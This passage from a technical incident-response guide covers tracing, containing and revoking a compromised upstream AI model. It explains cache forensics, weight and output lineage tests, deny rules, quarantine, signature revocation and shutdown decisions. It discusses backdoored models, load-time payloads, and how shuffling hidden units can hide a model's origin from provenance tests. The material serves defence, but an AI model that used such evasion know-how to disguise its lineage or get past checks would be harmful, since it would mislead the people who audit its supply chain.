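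Copies are easier to find than derivatives. A copy contains the same weights, so software can usually recognize it from the files alone. A fine-tune may share no files with the upstream model, so the adopter has to trace it through training records or compare its weights statistically.

### Where copies end up

The responder can search for the repository name, the commit hashes, and the digest of every file in every bad revision, all taken from the preserved evidence. The name takes several forms. A model called `owner/name` on the hub has a cache folder called `models--owner--name`, and may appear as just `name` in a script.

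| Place | How to search it | What that search misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hub caches on servers and workstations | Folder name, commit hash, digest | Downloads to a folder somebody chose |
| Package proxy or internal mirror | Download log, by repository name | Machines that went to the hub directly |
| Model registry and object storage | Digests, tensor hashes, file sizes | Quantized and fine-tuned versions |
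| Container images | Scan of every layer | Images that exist on only one machine |
| Local programs such as Ollama and LM Studio | Digests in their model folders | Files an engineer converted |
| Edge devices | Deployment records | Devices that somebody updated by hand |
| Backups | File names and sizes in the catalog | Archives without a readable catalog |
| Source code and settings | Text search for the name | Names that a program assembles while running |

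Download logs are a good place to start because they give machine names and dates, which the firm also needs to work out the exposure window. Searches elsewhere can miss copies. A container image consists of layers, and deleting a file in a later layer leaves it intact in the earlier one, so a scan of the running container can miss a model that is still in the image. Object stores often list a checksum that looks like a digest but, for a large file uploaded in parts, isn't the digest of the whole file. A server can also keep running a model from memory after someone has deleted the files, so the responder should query each inference server for the models it is serving.

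A good bill of materials would save much of this work. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components inside a product, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes the AI version as still immature as a record of security and provenance, and notes that no mechanism ties a model's name to a verified hash. An adopter that has such a list should check it first, but an entry that gives only the repository name is as vague as the September report, and one that includes the commit hash is much more useful.

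### Reading the Hugging Face cache

Most copies on servers are likely to be in the Hugging Face cache. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* specifies its layout, which Transformers, the serving program vLLM and recent versions of llama.cpp share. By default it is in each user's home directory, under `.cache/huggingface/hub`, but the environment variables `HF_HUB_CACHE` and `HF_HOME` can move it. Each model has one folder:

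```
models--owner--name/
  refs/main             commit hash of the latest download from "main"
  snapshots/<commit>/   one folder per revision, containing links
  blobs/<hash>          the files that the links point to
  .no_exist/<commit>/   empty markers for files the hub didn't have
```

The `snapshots` folder matters most. `refs/main` gives only the latest revision, but Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that the library keeps the files of earlier revisions when it downloads a new one. A server that fetched the model in March and again in August should therefore have a folder for each, unless somebody cleaned up the cache. If somebody did, `.no_exist` may still help. Loading software asks for optional files that many repositories lack, and the library records each miss there under the commit hash, so a listed commit shows that the machine requested that revision.

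Large files in `blobs` are named by their SHA-256 hash, but small files, including scripts and separate template files, are named by the SHA-1 hash that Git computes. Git's hash covers a short header as well as the contents, so responders need `git hash-object` rather than `sha1sum` to reproduce it. A responder who searches only for SHA-256 names will find the weights but miss the loader scripts, which in the firm's case are the files that could have run code.

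Two revisions with identical weights share one weight file. The cache tools therefore report when somebody last read the repository but not which revision they read, so the firm needs its deployment logs to find that out. For the same reason, deleting one revision leaves the weights in place if another revision uses them. On Windows machines without symbolic links, revisions don't share files. The library puts ordinary files straight into `snapshots` and doesn't use `blobs`, so a search for blob names finds nothing on those machines.

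The Python function `scan_cache_dir()` lists cached repositories and revisions, and a management tool can run it on every machine. Older instructions use the command `huggingface-cli`, which Hugging Face replaced with `hf` in *huggingface_hub v1.0*.

Backups may not contain the cache. According to *Understand caching*, the library creates a file called `CACHEDIR.TAG`, which marks the folder as one that backup programs can skip because its contents can be downloaded again. This reduces the risk of restoring a bad model by accident. But a firm that no longer has its March copy on its servers may not find it in the backups either, and by then the hub may have removed the repository too.

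### Why file digests miss converted copies

Several harmless operations change a file's bytes, and therefore its digest, without changing the model. Large models are split into several files called shards. Saving a model again with a different shard size gives every file a new digest, although every weight is the same. Converting from pickle to safetensors has the same effect.

Hashing each tensor separately makes it possible to match copied weights regardless of which file they are in. A tensor is one block of numbers, such as a layer's weight matrix, and a model with the layout of Llama 3 8B has 291 of them. The safetensors header gives the position of each tensor, so a short program can read each block, compute its SHA-256 digest and store the result with the tensor's shape and number type. Recent PyTorch checkpoints are ZIP archives that hold each block of numbers as a separate entry,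 so a program can usually hash those too without opening the pickle inside.

| What somebody did to the model | File digest | Tensor hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed a file | Matches | All match |
| Saved it with different shards | Differs | All match |
| Converted pickle to safetensors at the same precision | Differs | All match |
| Converted it to GGUF at full precision | Differs | Most match, once the program reverses the converter's changes |
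| Converted bfloat16 numbers to float16 | Differs | Almost none match, because the two formats store the same number as different bits |
| Quantized it to four bits | Differs | Only small tensors that the quantizer left alone |
| Fine-tuned some of the layers | Differs | Only the frozen layers |

Partial matches are useful but easy to misread. If the upstream model is itself a fine-tune of a widely used base model, some of its tensors may be identical to the base's, and those will match many of the firm's other models that share that base. The firm should remove from its search list every tensor that also appears in the base model.

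For quantized copies the responder has to compare numbers approximately. The simplest measure is the cosine similarity of the two models' weights, written as long lists $x$ and $y$:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The similarity between two models' weights is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if the models were trained separately. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that estimates this similarity from a sample of the weights. The tool reads about half a million numbers from each matrix it samples, at the same positions in both models. In a test on a four-bit GGUF copy of Mistral 7B, it read 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file and found a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. For Llama-type models, the GGUF converter reorders the rows of some attention matrices,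 so the tool had to undo this reordering before comparing them.

The tool can't unpack GPTQ or AWQ, two other common four-bit formats. At four bits, it also can't always tell a quantized copy from a lightly fine-tuned model, but this hardly matters during an incident because both are suspect.

### Searching the lineage graph

An adopter can search the lineage graph from the bad revision outward, following its edges, which are the steps that made one model from another:

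1. Put the bad revision on a list, with every copy of it.
2. Take one item from the list and find everything made from it, using training settings, merge recipes, registry entries, job logs and declared parents.
3. For each result, write down the type of edge, the date, the machine, and whether the evidence is a log, a declaration or a statistical match.
4. Add each result to the list unless it has been there before. Record the new edge either way, because a merge can descend from the bad model by two routes.
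5. Repeat until the list is empty.
6. Take every remaining model that has no recorded parent and compare it with the bad one.

Datasets belong in the graph too. A distilled model learned from its teacher's saved answers, and those answers may since have gone into other training sets. If the graph contains only models, the search will miss any model trained on those answers.

The edge label tells the firm where to look for records, and later it will help to decide which derivatives can stay.

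| Edge | Where the record usually is | What the weights show |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Conversion script, file name | Near-identical values |
| Full fine-tune | Training settings, job log | Strong resemblance to the parent |
| Adapter | The adapter's settings file, which usually names a parent or a folder | Nothing by itself, because it contains only changes |
| Merge | Merge recipe | A weighted mixture of the parents |
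| Distillation | Job that generated the training data | No link to the teacher's weights |

Searching for descendants of the compromised revision, instead of the whole repository, can save work. If the hostile change came in July, a fine-tune made in April from the March revision isn't a descendant of the bad version. But if the training log has only the repository name, the fine-tune stays on the list of possible descendants until someone confirms from a date or a cache folder that it came from an earlier revision.

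A payload that runs when the model loads could also have tampered with unrelated models on the same machine, so the search has to follow links to models made or stored on that machine, as well as links to models made from the compromised one.

Software for recording all this automatically is weak. SLSA and in-toto are the usual frameworks for signed records of how software was built, but Cesarano and Monperrus argue that these frameworks can't represent lineage with several parents, non-repeatable steps and more than one organization. Most adopters will have to assemble the lineage graph from logs and conversations with the machine-learning team.

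### What declared parents leave out

Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent in an optional metadata field, `base_model`, but nobody verifies the entry. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier study that found no documented parent for more than 60 percent of the models on the hub. A search that relies on this field will miss most public derivatives and all private ones.

Missing tags also break lineage chains in the middle. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compared lineage chains on the hub before and after filling in missing labels. Seven patterns that seemed to have disappeared from the incomplete data were all parts of longer chains that began with a merge or an earlier fine-tune. An adopter might therefore see a model labeled as a fine-tune of a harmless-looking parent and not learn that the parent was a merge containing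 the compromised model. For a distilled model, the tag may name the small model that training started from and omit the teacher.

### Inferring a parent from the weights

When the records are missing, the weights are often good evidence of whether one model derives from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models began from separate random starting weights. It relies on the order of the hidden units, the thousands of computing elements in each layer. That order is arbitrary, since swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the output. But ordinary training doesn't reorder the units, so unit 500 in a fine-tune still resembles unit 500 in its parent. In two independently trained models, the units at that position would resemble each other only by chance.

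For models with the same architecture, the test works as follows:

1. From one layer of each model, take the matrix whose rows each belong to one hidden unit.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every row of the first matrix and every row of the second, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Let $\pi(i)$ be the partner of row $i$.
3. Measure how well the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation for $h$ units:

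$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

4. Convert $r$ to a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that high if the models were independent.
5. Combine the p-values $p_\ell$ of all $L$ layers with Fisher's method, which compares $-2\sum_\ell \ln p_\ell$ with a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, and it identified all 69 related pairs. In the comparisons they list for Llama 2, p-values were below $10^{-307}$ for related models and ranged from 0.16 to 0.88 for unrelated ones. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. Plain cosine similarity might not do as well. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that similarity scores from direct weight comparison dropped clearly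 for some heavily fine-tuned descendants of Llama 2.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the test by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues built a second version to handle this. It pairs the two models' hidden units twice, using two matrices that any such shuffle must change in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. This version no longer gives exact p-values, but it separated related from unrelated models in their experiments and worked across some differences in architecture. An adopter probably needs it only for models from outside, since its own engineers had no reason to disguise a model's origin.

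The more serious problem for an adopter is that the test shows whether two models are related, not whether one descends from the other. It counts two fine-tunes of the same clean base as related, just as it does a parent and child. If the compromised upstream model is a fine-tune of Llama 3, every Llama 3 derivative in the firm will test positive.

A method that Bin Adil and Aamir designed for merges can help with this. Call the clean ancestor's weights $x_0$, the candidate parents' weights $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and the suspect's weights $y$. Their tool finds the coefficients $\beta_i$ that best fit

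$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

Subtracting the ancestor removes what the whole family shares and leaves only the changes that each fine-tune made. A child of the bad model should have a coefficient near 1 for that model, and a sibling should have one near 0. In one test, the tool gave a model's true parent a coefficient of 1.000 and two decoys about zero. For Monarch-7B, a merge with a published recipe of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The candidates have to include the true parent. When it was missing, the tool gave a grandparent a coefficient of 0.44.

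*Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method for determining which of two related models was derived from the other, using further models as reference points ("witnesses"). With all the witnesses, the method correctly distinguished parent from child for all 37 links in three model families after 8-bit quantization. It can usually show that a merged model descends from its family's root model, but it can't identify which models were merged.

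As a general scanner, modelDNA found the right parent among eight candidates for all 13 models in its main benchmark, and none of 107 wrong pairings passed its threshold. The test was small, and the tool's own makers ran it. modelDNA can't read `.bin` checkpoints or detect distillation, and it found no match for a model expanded from 32 layers to 48. Bin Adil and Aamir wanted to avoid false accusations, so the tool reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more and labels anything from 0.50 to 0.90 inconclusive. A responder has more to lose from a missed match than from a false one, and should examine the inconclusive results by hand.

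### Inferring a parent from the answers

Distilled models and models behind an API need a test that uses only outputs. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes one that uses 40 multiple-choice questions on which the source model consistently and strongly favors one wrong option that an unrelated model rarely picks. Shared unusual mistakes suggest a common origin, while shared right answers are weak evidence because good models agree on them. The suspect model answers each question four times, with the options in different positions, and its score is the fraction of the 160 answers that match the source's.

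In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B matched Qwen2.5-7B's choice on 39 of 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen3 model matched it on 10. Across 770 pairs, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled models, *Stemma* caught 87.8 percent of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated ones. The best of four older methods caught 19.4 percent. Much of that gap came from prompt formats. When every model received plain prompts, the best older method caught 81.6 percent and *Stemma* caught 89.8 percent.

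A firm that tested 300 unrelated models at that threshold would expect about three false matches, and it would miss roughly one related model in eight. The method also assumes that nobody has trained the suspect to answer differently, and weak models, possibly including small students, may not answer multiple-choice questions reliably. Like the weight tests, it can group related models but can't show which came first. The responder has to run the compromised model to choose the questions, and should do so on an isolated machine with trusted loading code. For distillation, the log of the job that generated the training data is better evidence than any of these tests.

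### How far flagged models spread

Nguyen and colleagues measured how widely questionable models spread through public software. In January 2026 they took 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged, mostly for files that could run code when opened. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, followed `base_model` tags to find fine-tunes, and looked for the names in Spaces, the apps that Hugging Face hosts.

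| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| GitHub code | 3,757 of the models (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages, mostly container images, from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tunes on Hugging Face | 419 child models, made from 136 of the flagged models |
| Hosted apps | 1,239 apps, using 657 of the flagged models |

A single model can require many separate searches. The name of one sentiment classifier, `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, appeared 594 times in 449 repositories and in 82 hosted apps. The model also had 24 fine-tunes, only four of which had moved to safetensors. One repository that used it, the automation tool activepieces, also publishes container images, so a company could have installed a reference to the model without visiting Hugging Face.

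These numbers don't measure how many systems were infected. Some of the code that references a model may never run, and the most frequently referenced model was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. Ali and Case could confirm few flagged models as malicious, so the models flagged in this study probably include many harmless ones. But the search missed private code, other hubs and names that programs assemble while running. Most uploaders also leave out the tags used to count fine-tunes, so the true number of children is almost certainly higher than 419.

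Nguyen and colleagues then examined how 1,156 Python files load the models. They identified 554 relevant loading paths and judged that 553 lacked a safeguard or disabled one, including 48 that turned on remote code. The count of 553 may overstate the danger, because it includes calls that leave out PyTorch's restriction setting, which recent versions turn on by default. They found no hash check in any recurring pattern.

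Their analysis also shows why a text search for the name is only a first step. Sometimes the name is right next to the loading function, but often a programmer has put it in a variable, a settings file, or a helper function that other code calls without mentioning the model. The responder has to follow each match to the code that loads the file.

### A comparison with Log4j

Log4j is a free Java logging library that developers had built into thousands of other products. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw that let attackers take control of systems using it, and organizations had to find their copies immediately. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, reported in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that one federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours finding and fixing affected systems, equivalent to about 16 people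 working for a year.

The board found that Log4j had no "customer list", and that copies embedded in other components were hard to find with common scanning methods. Many organizations had to wait for their vendors to tell them whether a product was affected. The board interviewed representatives of SBOM users, and none reported using an SBOM to find Log4j, though SBOMs should have helped. The organizations that did best already knew which systems they had and where they used the library. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

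Models are easier to find than Log4j in some ways. A 16-gigabyte file stands out on a disk, and a mid-sized firm has far fewer models than Java programs. But an embedded copy of Log4j usually still contained `JndiLookup.class`, a recognizable file that responders could search for and delete, and a fine-tuned model has no such part. Few adopters should need anything like 33,000 hours, but as with Log4j, the firm has to ask its suppliers, because bought software may contain the upstream model under another name.

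### The search at the hypothetical firm

The firm blocks new downloads and starts with the download log and a scan of every cache. It then hashes tensors in shared storage, and finally compares the weights of anything still unexplained. Suppose it finds the following:

| What it finds | What revealed it | Link to the upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| March and August revisions on the product servers | Cache folders | Copies |
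| A June container image of the staff assistant | Layer scan | Copy |
| A folder called `base-v2` in object storage | Tensor hashes | Copy with different shards |
| Four-bit GGUF files on three laptops | Weight comparison | Quantized |
| Fine-tunes A and B, with nine intermediate checkpoints | Training logs | Full fine-tunes |
| Fine-tune C | The adapter's settings file | Adapter |
| The merge | Merge recipe | Through fine-tune A, and through the other company's fine-tune |
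| 40,000 generated contract summaries | Job log | Outputs of fine-tune B |
| The 1-billion-parameter laptop model | Job log | Distilled from those summaries |

Nobody had mentioned the GGUF files, the checkpoints or `base-v2`. An engineer could later restart training from one of the checkpoints and reintroduce the compromised model. The merge descends from the upstream model through two routes, so replacing fine-tune A with a clean version wouldn't clear it. The summaries need their own label in case another team has used them for training.

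The firm can roughly estimate how many copies it has missed by comparing two searches, a method that biologists use to count animals. If one search finds $n_1$ copies, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ copies turn up in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the download log leads to 12 copies and the disk scan finds 15, with 10 in common. The firm has found 17 copies, and the estimate is 18, so about one is probably still missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, which they never quite are. A laptop that someone used only at home might be missing from both the log and the scan, which would make the true number higher. The firm should keep a list of machines it couldn't search, with a person responsible for each, and check them when they reconnect.

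## Revoking approval and taking the model out of service

The firm can stop using the model before it has found every copy. It can take both products offline in minutes, while the search for forgotten copies may go on for days. But the order of the steps matters, because a hasty shutdown can destroy evidence, and some systems restart a model that an engineer has just stopped.

### The order of containment

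1. Snapshot the evidence: the model folder, the logs, and the memory of any machine where hostile code may be running.
2. Cut network access in both directions. Blocking outgoing connections stops hostile code from sending data out. Diverting incoming requests stops people and programs from receiving the model's answers.
3. Block new downloads.
4. Stop new deployments.
5. Stop the running instances.

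The first two steps swap places if a machine may be sending out credentials at that moment.

Stopping the instances comes last because the system running them may restart them automatically. Many firms run models on Kubernetes, which keeps a set number of copies of a service running across a group of machines. If an engineer kills one copy, Kubernetes usually starts a replacement within seconds, using the same settings. If nobody has blocked downloads or pinned a revision, the replacement may fetch a newer and worse version. Waiting adds little risk, since a process that receives no requests and has no network access can't do much harm beyond its own machine.

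### What each control reaches

| Control | What it acts on | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the allowlist of approved models | Future decisions to use the model | Everything already deployed, and pipelines that never check the list |
| Deny rule by repository name at a proxy | Requests for that repository, including later revisions | Re-uploads, other hubs, machines that bypass the proxy |
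| Deny rule by digest at a proxy | The same file under any name | Converted or edited files, files already inside the firm, machines that bypass the proxy |
| Deployment admission check | New workloads in the cluster | Running workloads, laptops, servers outside the cluster |
| Cache purge | Files on one machine's disk | Models in memory, container images, other machines |

Taking a model off the allowlist changes nothing on a server unless some software checks the list before loading a model. Models derived from it usually have their own entries, so the firm has to remove fine-tune A and the others separately.

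Name rules and digest rules work best together. A name rule catches new revisions from the same uploader, whose digests are not yet known, while a digest rule catches the same files re-uploaded under another account. Permitting models by name alone is riskier, because an attacker can take over an abandoned name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a fictional organization that deletes its Hugging Face account. An attacker then registers the free name and uploads a compromised model at the old address, and every pipeline that still uses the name will fetch it.

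A digest rule needs a proxy that handles whole files, such as an internal mirror that stores each model before passing it on. A proxy that only relays encrypted traffic can log which site a machine contacts, but not which file it fetches. The rule should leave out files that trusted models also use, such as a standard tokenizer or a license text, or it will block those models too.

An admission check runs when Kubernetes is about to start a workload. For signed container images, a controller evaluates the firm's policy and refuses the workload if the check fails (Kubernetes, 2023). But many containers download their model after they start, so an approved image can still load a bad model. Sigstore, a free set of tools for signing software, has an add-on that verifies signed models before workloads use them, as its *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains. The add-on finds those workloads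 by their labels, so it probably misses unlabeled ones.

Responders should copy the evidence and block downloads before purging the cache. If downloads aren't blocked, the next restart will fetch the files again. Hugging Face's library has an offline setting that prevents new downloads by stopping contact with the hub, but the library will still load a bad revision from the cache.

### Why pinned versions stay and removed models survive

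Pinning a dependency to a fixed version protects an adopter from a bad version released later. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, users downloaded them over 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs did not pin a version and so fetched the newest one. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* quotes the maintainers as saying that their official container image was not affected because it pins its dependencies.

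If the pinned version is compromised, every restart, added server and rollback loads the same bad files, even after the maker has published a clean revision. To remove that version, someone has to change each pin in the source code, launch scripts and container recipes, or block the digests so that the pinned download fails. Blocking the download may not be enough on a machine that already has the files, because Hugging Face's library can use the cached copy when it can't connect to the hub.

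Removing a model from a hub is similarly limited because it only stops downloads from that hub. Hugging Face disabled all five Malspark repositories, but KIberblick still found one of the files on Ollama. Revocations are even harder to communicate to machines without an internet connection. The design notes for Notary V2, a system for signing container images, require that users on an isolated network be able to find out when a publisher has revoked something. For a model, that probably means someone has to carry an updated deny list into the network, which nobody will do unless it is part of their job.

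### Yanking and quarantine

PyPI has two ways to withdraw a package without deleting it, and they have very different effects on people who already use it.

| | Yank | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The package's owner | A PyPI administrator, or an automatic rule |
| What it covers | One release | The whole project |
| New installs | Installers normally skip the release | Impossible from PyPI |
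| Reinstalls pinned to that version | Usually still work, ideally with a warning | Fail |
| Code already on disk | Stays | Stays |

Stufft (2019), in *PEP 592*, proposed yanking as a way for authors to withdraw a file without breaking projects pinned to that exact version. The Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking* requires an installer to skip a yanked release if another version will do, but the installer may still install one that a lock file names. Yanking suits a release with an ordinary bug but would be a poor response to malware, because automated systems that pinned the bad version could go on installing it.

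When an index quarantines a project, the Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* forbids it to offer any of the project's files or accept new uploads. Users of good earlier releases lose access too, a drawback PyPI accepted when it introduced the feature. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that administrators had quarantined about 140 projects since August of that year and released only one. Before quarantine was available, their main tool was deleting the whole project, which they could hardly ever reverse.

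Even with a fast quarantine, a compromised package stays available for some time. In the LiteLLM case, the first report came 79 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine took another 72 minutes. Reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of telnyx, another package in the same campaign, but only 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

An adopter can build both yanking and quarantine into its own model registry. Yanking suits a model that its maker has withdrawn without evidence of malice, because running services can still reload it but new projects should not adopt it. Quarantine suits a malicious model. If possible, the firm should quarantine individual revisions rather than the whole repository, so that a clean March revision remains available. Its internal mirrors must also apply any change in a model's status. PyPI's rules let a mirror drop a yanked file or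 keep it marked as yanked, but not keep it unmarked. Since 2025, mirrors and installers have also been able to read a PyPI project's quarantine status automatically (PyPI, 2025).

### What revoking a signature can mean

A model signature links a set of files to whoever signed them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of all the model's files and their hashes. The verifier checks who signed the list, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. The signer can use an ordinary key, a certificate or Sigstore, which requires no long-lived key. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the signature.

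Nobody can take a signature back, because it remains mathematically valid. Revocation therefore means changing the rules that the verifier applies. Sigstore's *Don’t Panic*, a playbook for compromised accounts, covers several ways to do this:

- Withdraw one artifact, by adding its digest to a blocklist. Other models from the same signer still pass.
- Withdraw an identity, by deleting it from the list of permitted signers. Every model that only this identity signed then fails, including the good ones. The firm can restore the identity once its owner has recovered the account.
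- Replace a key. If someone steals a long-lived signing key, everything signed with it is in doubt. The Notary V2 notes let a publisher name a time after which nobody should trust the key, so that earlier signatures stay valid.

How much approval to revoke depends on what went wrong. If an attacker took over a maker's account in July, the firm can reject anything the account signed between then and its recovery, and keep a revision signed in March. If the maker knowingly signed a malicious model, the firm should stop trusting the maker. In both cases, the firm should add the bad files' digests to its blocklist. Sigstore's *Threat Model* leaves these choices to each verifier's policy.

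CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats a signature as a claim by a named party, and advises consumers to reduce their trust in anyone whose claim proves false. The claim may be that the files have certain digests, that a particular process produced them, or that the model has some property, such as a test score. The paper doesn't give a procedure for revoking a model. Its most useful advice for an incident is to verify signatures as close as possible to use, ideally just before a server loads the model into memory. If the firm checks only at download, a revocation in September won't affect a model it downloaded in March, whereas a check at every load would block the model at the next restart.

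CoSAI also describes a more mature stage in which each derivative model's signature refers to its parent's signature. In principle, a policy could then block every model descended from a revoked one. Few adopters are likely to have this today, and without it, revoking an upstream model does not block the models fine-tuned from it.

Quantized files are a larger gap, because makers usually sign only the full-precision weights, while many people run a four-bit version that somebody else produced. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about its build for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly. In a trial on four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight quantized files, but only after supplying two details that the model cards left out. If a maker revokes its signature on the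 original weights, an adopter usually can't use signatures to tell which GGUF files were made from those weights.

Proposals for new standards don't yet close these gaps. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signatures for everything from training data to individual answers, but its revocation clause covers only the keys that sign answers. The draft was one person's proposal and was due to expire in October 2026.

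The firm's upstream model has no signature, but the firm can still sign its own approvals. An internal identity signs the digests of each model that passes review, and servers load only models with that signature. To revoke a model, the firm adds one digest to the blocklist, whether or not the maker signed anything.

### Who can switch the model off

CoSAI's role matrix makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline but omits the product's owner, who probably knows best what harm an outage would do. The firm should add the owner to it as someone to consult, without a veto.

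The incident commander may be asleep when the report arrives. PyPI designed its quarantine controls for administrators who often act from a phone, at night or on holidays. A firm can similarly let any on-call engineer switch a model off, but let only the commander switch it back on. A mistaken shutdown interrupts service for some hours, but the commander can reverse it, unlike the theft of customer data.

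### Weighing the cost of an outage

Let $c$ be the cost of an outage per hour, $h$ the damage per hour if the report is true and the service stays on, and $p$ the probability that the report is true. Switching off is cheaper on average when

$$p > \frac{c}{h}$$

Suppose an outage of the staff assistant costs the firm $500 an hour, and a compromised assistant would do $10,000 of damage an hour. The firm should switch it off if the report of a compromise has more than a 5 percent chance of being true. If the figures for the support chatbot are $1,000 and $4,000, the threshold is 25 percent. These dollar figures are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses, but they illustrate why the firm shouldn't take down either product because of a scanner flag alone, which has about a 1.4 percent chance of being right, and should take down both if a researcher publishes an analysis showing the compromise.

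Damage from the past six months doesn't belong in $h$, because switching the model off can't undo it. If a payload stole the firm's keys in March, a shutdown in September won't get them back, and replacing them is more urgent than the shutdown. A backdoored model might also do nothing for weeks and then cause the whole loss in one request, so the firm should take the worst plausible case seriously even when the average looks tolerable.

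### Fallback models and restricted service

A fallback makes an outage less disruptive. It could be the model the product used before, a model from another maker behind an API, or a queue for human staff. CoSAI recommends standardizing fallback modes in advance, which makes sense because prompts written for one model often work badly with another. The firm has to check that the fallback isn't related to the compromised model. The four-bit files on the engineers' laptops, for example, would be easy to deploy but are copies of the same model. An outside API may receive customer data that the firm has promised to keep in-house, so legal staff should approve its use before an incident.

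The firm can instead restrict the service to reduce the possible damage. CoSAI's containment options include disabling an agent's tools, limiting request rates and requiring human review. The firm can also block the model server's outgoing connections and route all requests and answers through a gateway, so that the model can only produce text.

This is defensible for a suspected behavioral backdoor when a person reads each answer, can recognize a bad one, and loses little by missing one. It isn't defensible when another program acts on the text, or when readers tend to run what the model writes. The Mir2k models needed no tools because they prompted the user to paste in the command. It also doesn't address a load-time payload on the original host, where the hostile code may already be running beside the model. The firm would then need a clean machine and loading code that someone has read.

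### Immediate shutdown or staged withdrawal

The case for immediate shutdown is strongest when nobody knows what the fault is or what triggers it. A gradual withdrawal gives an attacker who notices it time to use stolen access or erase traces. It also tends to take longer than planned, so a team that intends to move the last customer by Friday may still be running the model a month later.

Withdrawing a model in stages limits the harm of an abrupt shutdown, since customers may depend on the service and many reports of compromise are wrong. A rushed replacement can also fail. Sigstore describes rebuilding and redeploying every container image as typically the safest repair after an account compromise, but warns that this can take a long time and interrupt services. The new images may also fail the firm's own checks if everyone who signed them has lost their signing rights.

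How quickly an adopter takes the model out of service should depend on what the model can access. The adopter can phase it out in stages if it was withdrawn without proven malice, or if no hostile code can have run and people check every answer. Otherwise the adopter should shut it down at once. Each stage needs a date and a named person responsible, and the adopter should cancel the schedule if new evidence of malice appears.

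### The firm's two products

The September message says only that the repository is malicious, and nobody has read the loader scripts yet. If the commander puts the chance that the message is true at 10 percent, that exceeds the 5 percent threshold for shutting off the staff assistant, so the commander shuts it off immediately. Employees can search documents the old way for a few days. A version without tools would be of little use, since all the assistant does is find documents and call tools.

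The firm turns off the chatbot too, even though its 25 percent threshold seems to favor leaving it on, because support staff can take over its customers. That cuts the cost of the outage from $1,000 an hour to perhaps $300 in overtime, which lowers the threshold to 7.5 percent. Suppose the firm also kept the smaller model, from an unrelated maker, that the chatbot used before March. Once the engineers have tested it on a clean server, it can take over simple questions without access to customer accounts.

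The commander asks for a reading of the loader scripts by the end of the day. What happens next depends on the result:

| Finding | Staff assistant | Support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Load-time payload | Off until its hosts are clean | Older model, on a clean server |
| Behavioral backdoor, or still unclear | Off | Older model, or drafts that staff read before sending |
| Withdrawal without proven malice | Back on while legal staff check the license | Back on while legal staff check the license |

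The digest rules have to include fine-tune A and the merge, since blocking the upstream files doesn't stop either of them. Blocking the upstream weights should also stop fine-tune C, the code-review adapter, so its users need a warning.

The engineers should then test the block by trying to deploy the bad revision in an isolated part of the cluster and confirming that the admission check refuses it. They should also read the proxy's log of refused downloads every day for the next few weeks. Each refusal comes from a machine still trying to fetch the model, and some of those machines won't be on the firm's list.

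## Cleaning hosts and replacing exposed credentials

Suppose the engineer reading the hypothetical firm's loader scripts finds hostile code that first appears in a July revision. The March scripts are clean, but the servers fetched a newer revision in August. The firm has already turned off both products, but any key the payload stole still works until somebody revokes it. The firm has to work out which credentials the payload could have read, rebuild the machines it ran on, and revoke those credentials.

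### What a load-time payload can read

A payload can read whatever the program that loaded the model could read.

| Credential | Where a payload finds it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | The settings a program receives when it starts | Databases, outside services |
| Hub token | An environment variable or a small file in the user's home folder | Private models, and publishing rights if the token allows writing |
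| Cloud key | Files such as `~/.aws/credentials` | Storage, servers, other secrets |
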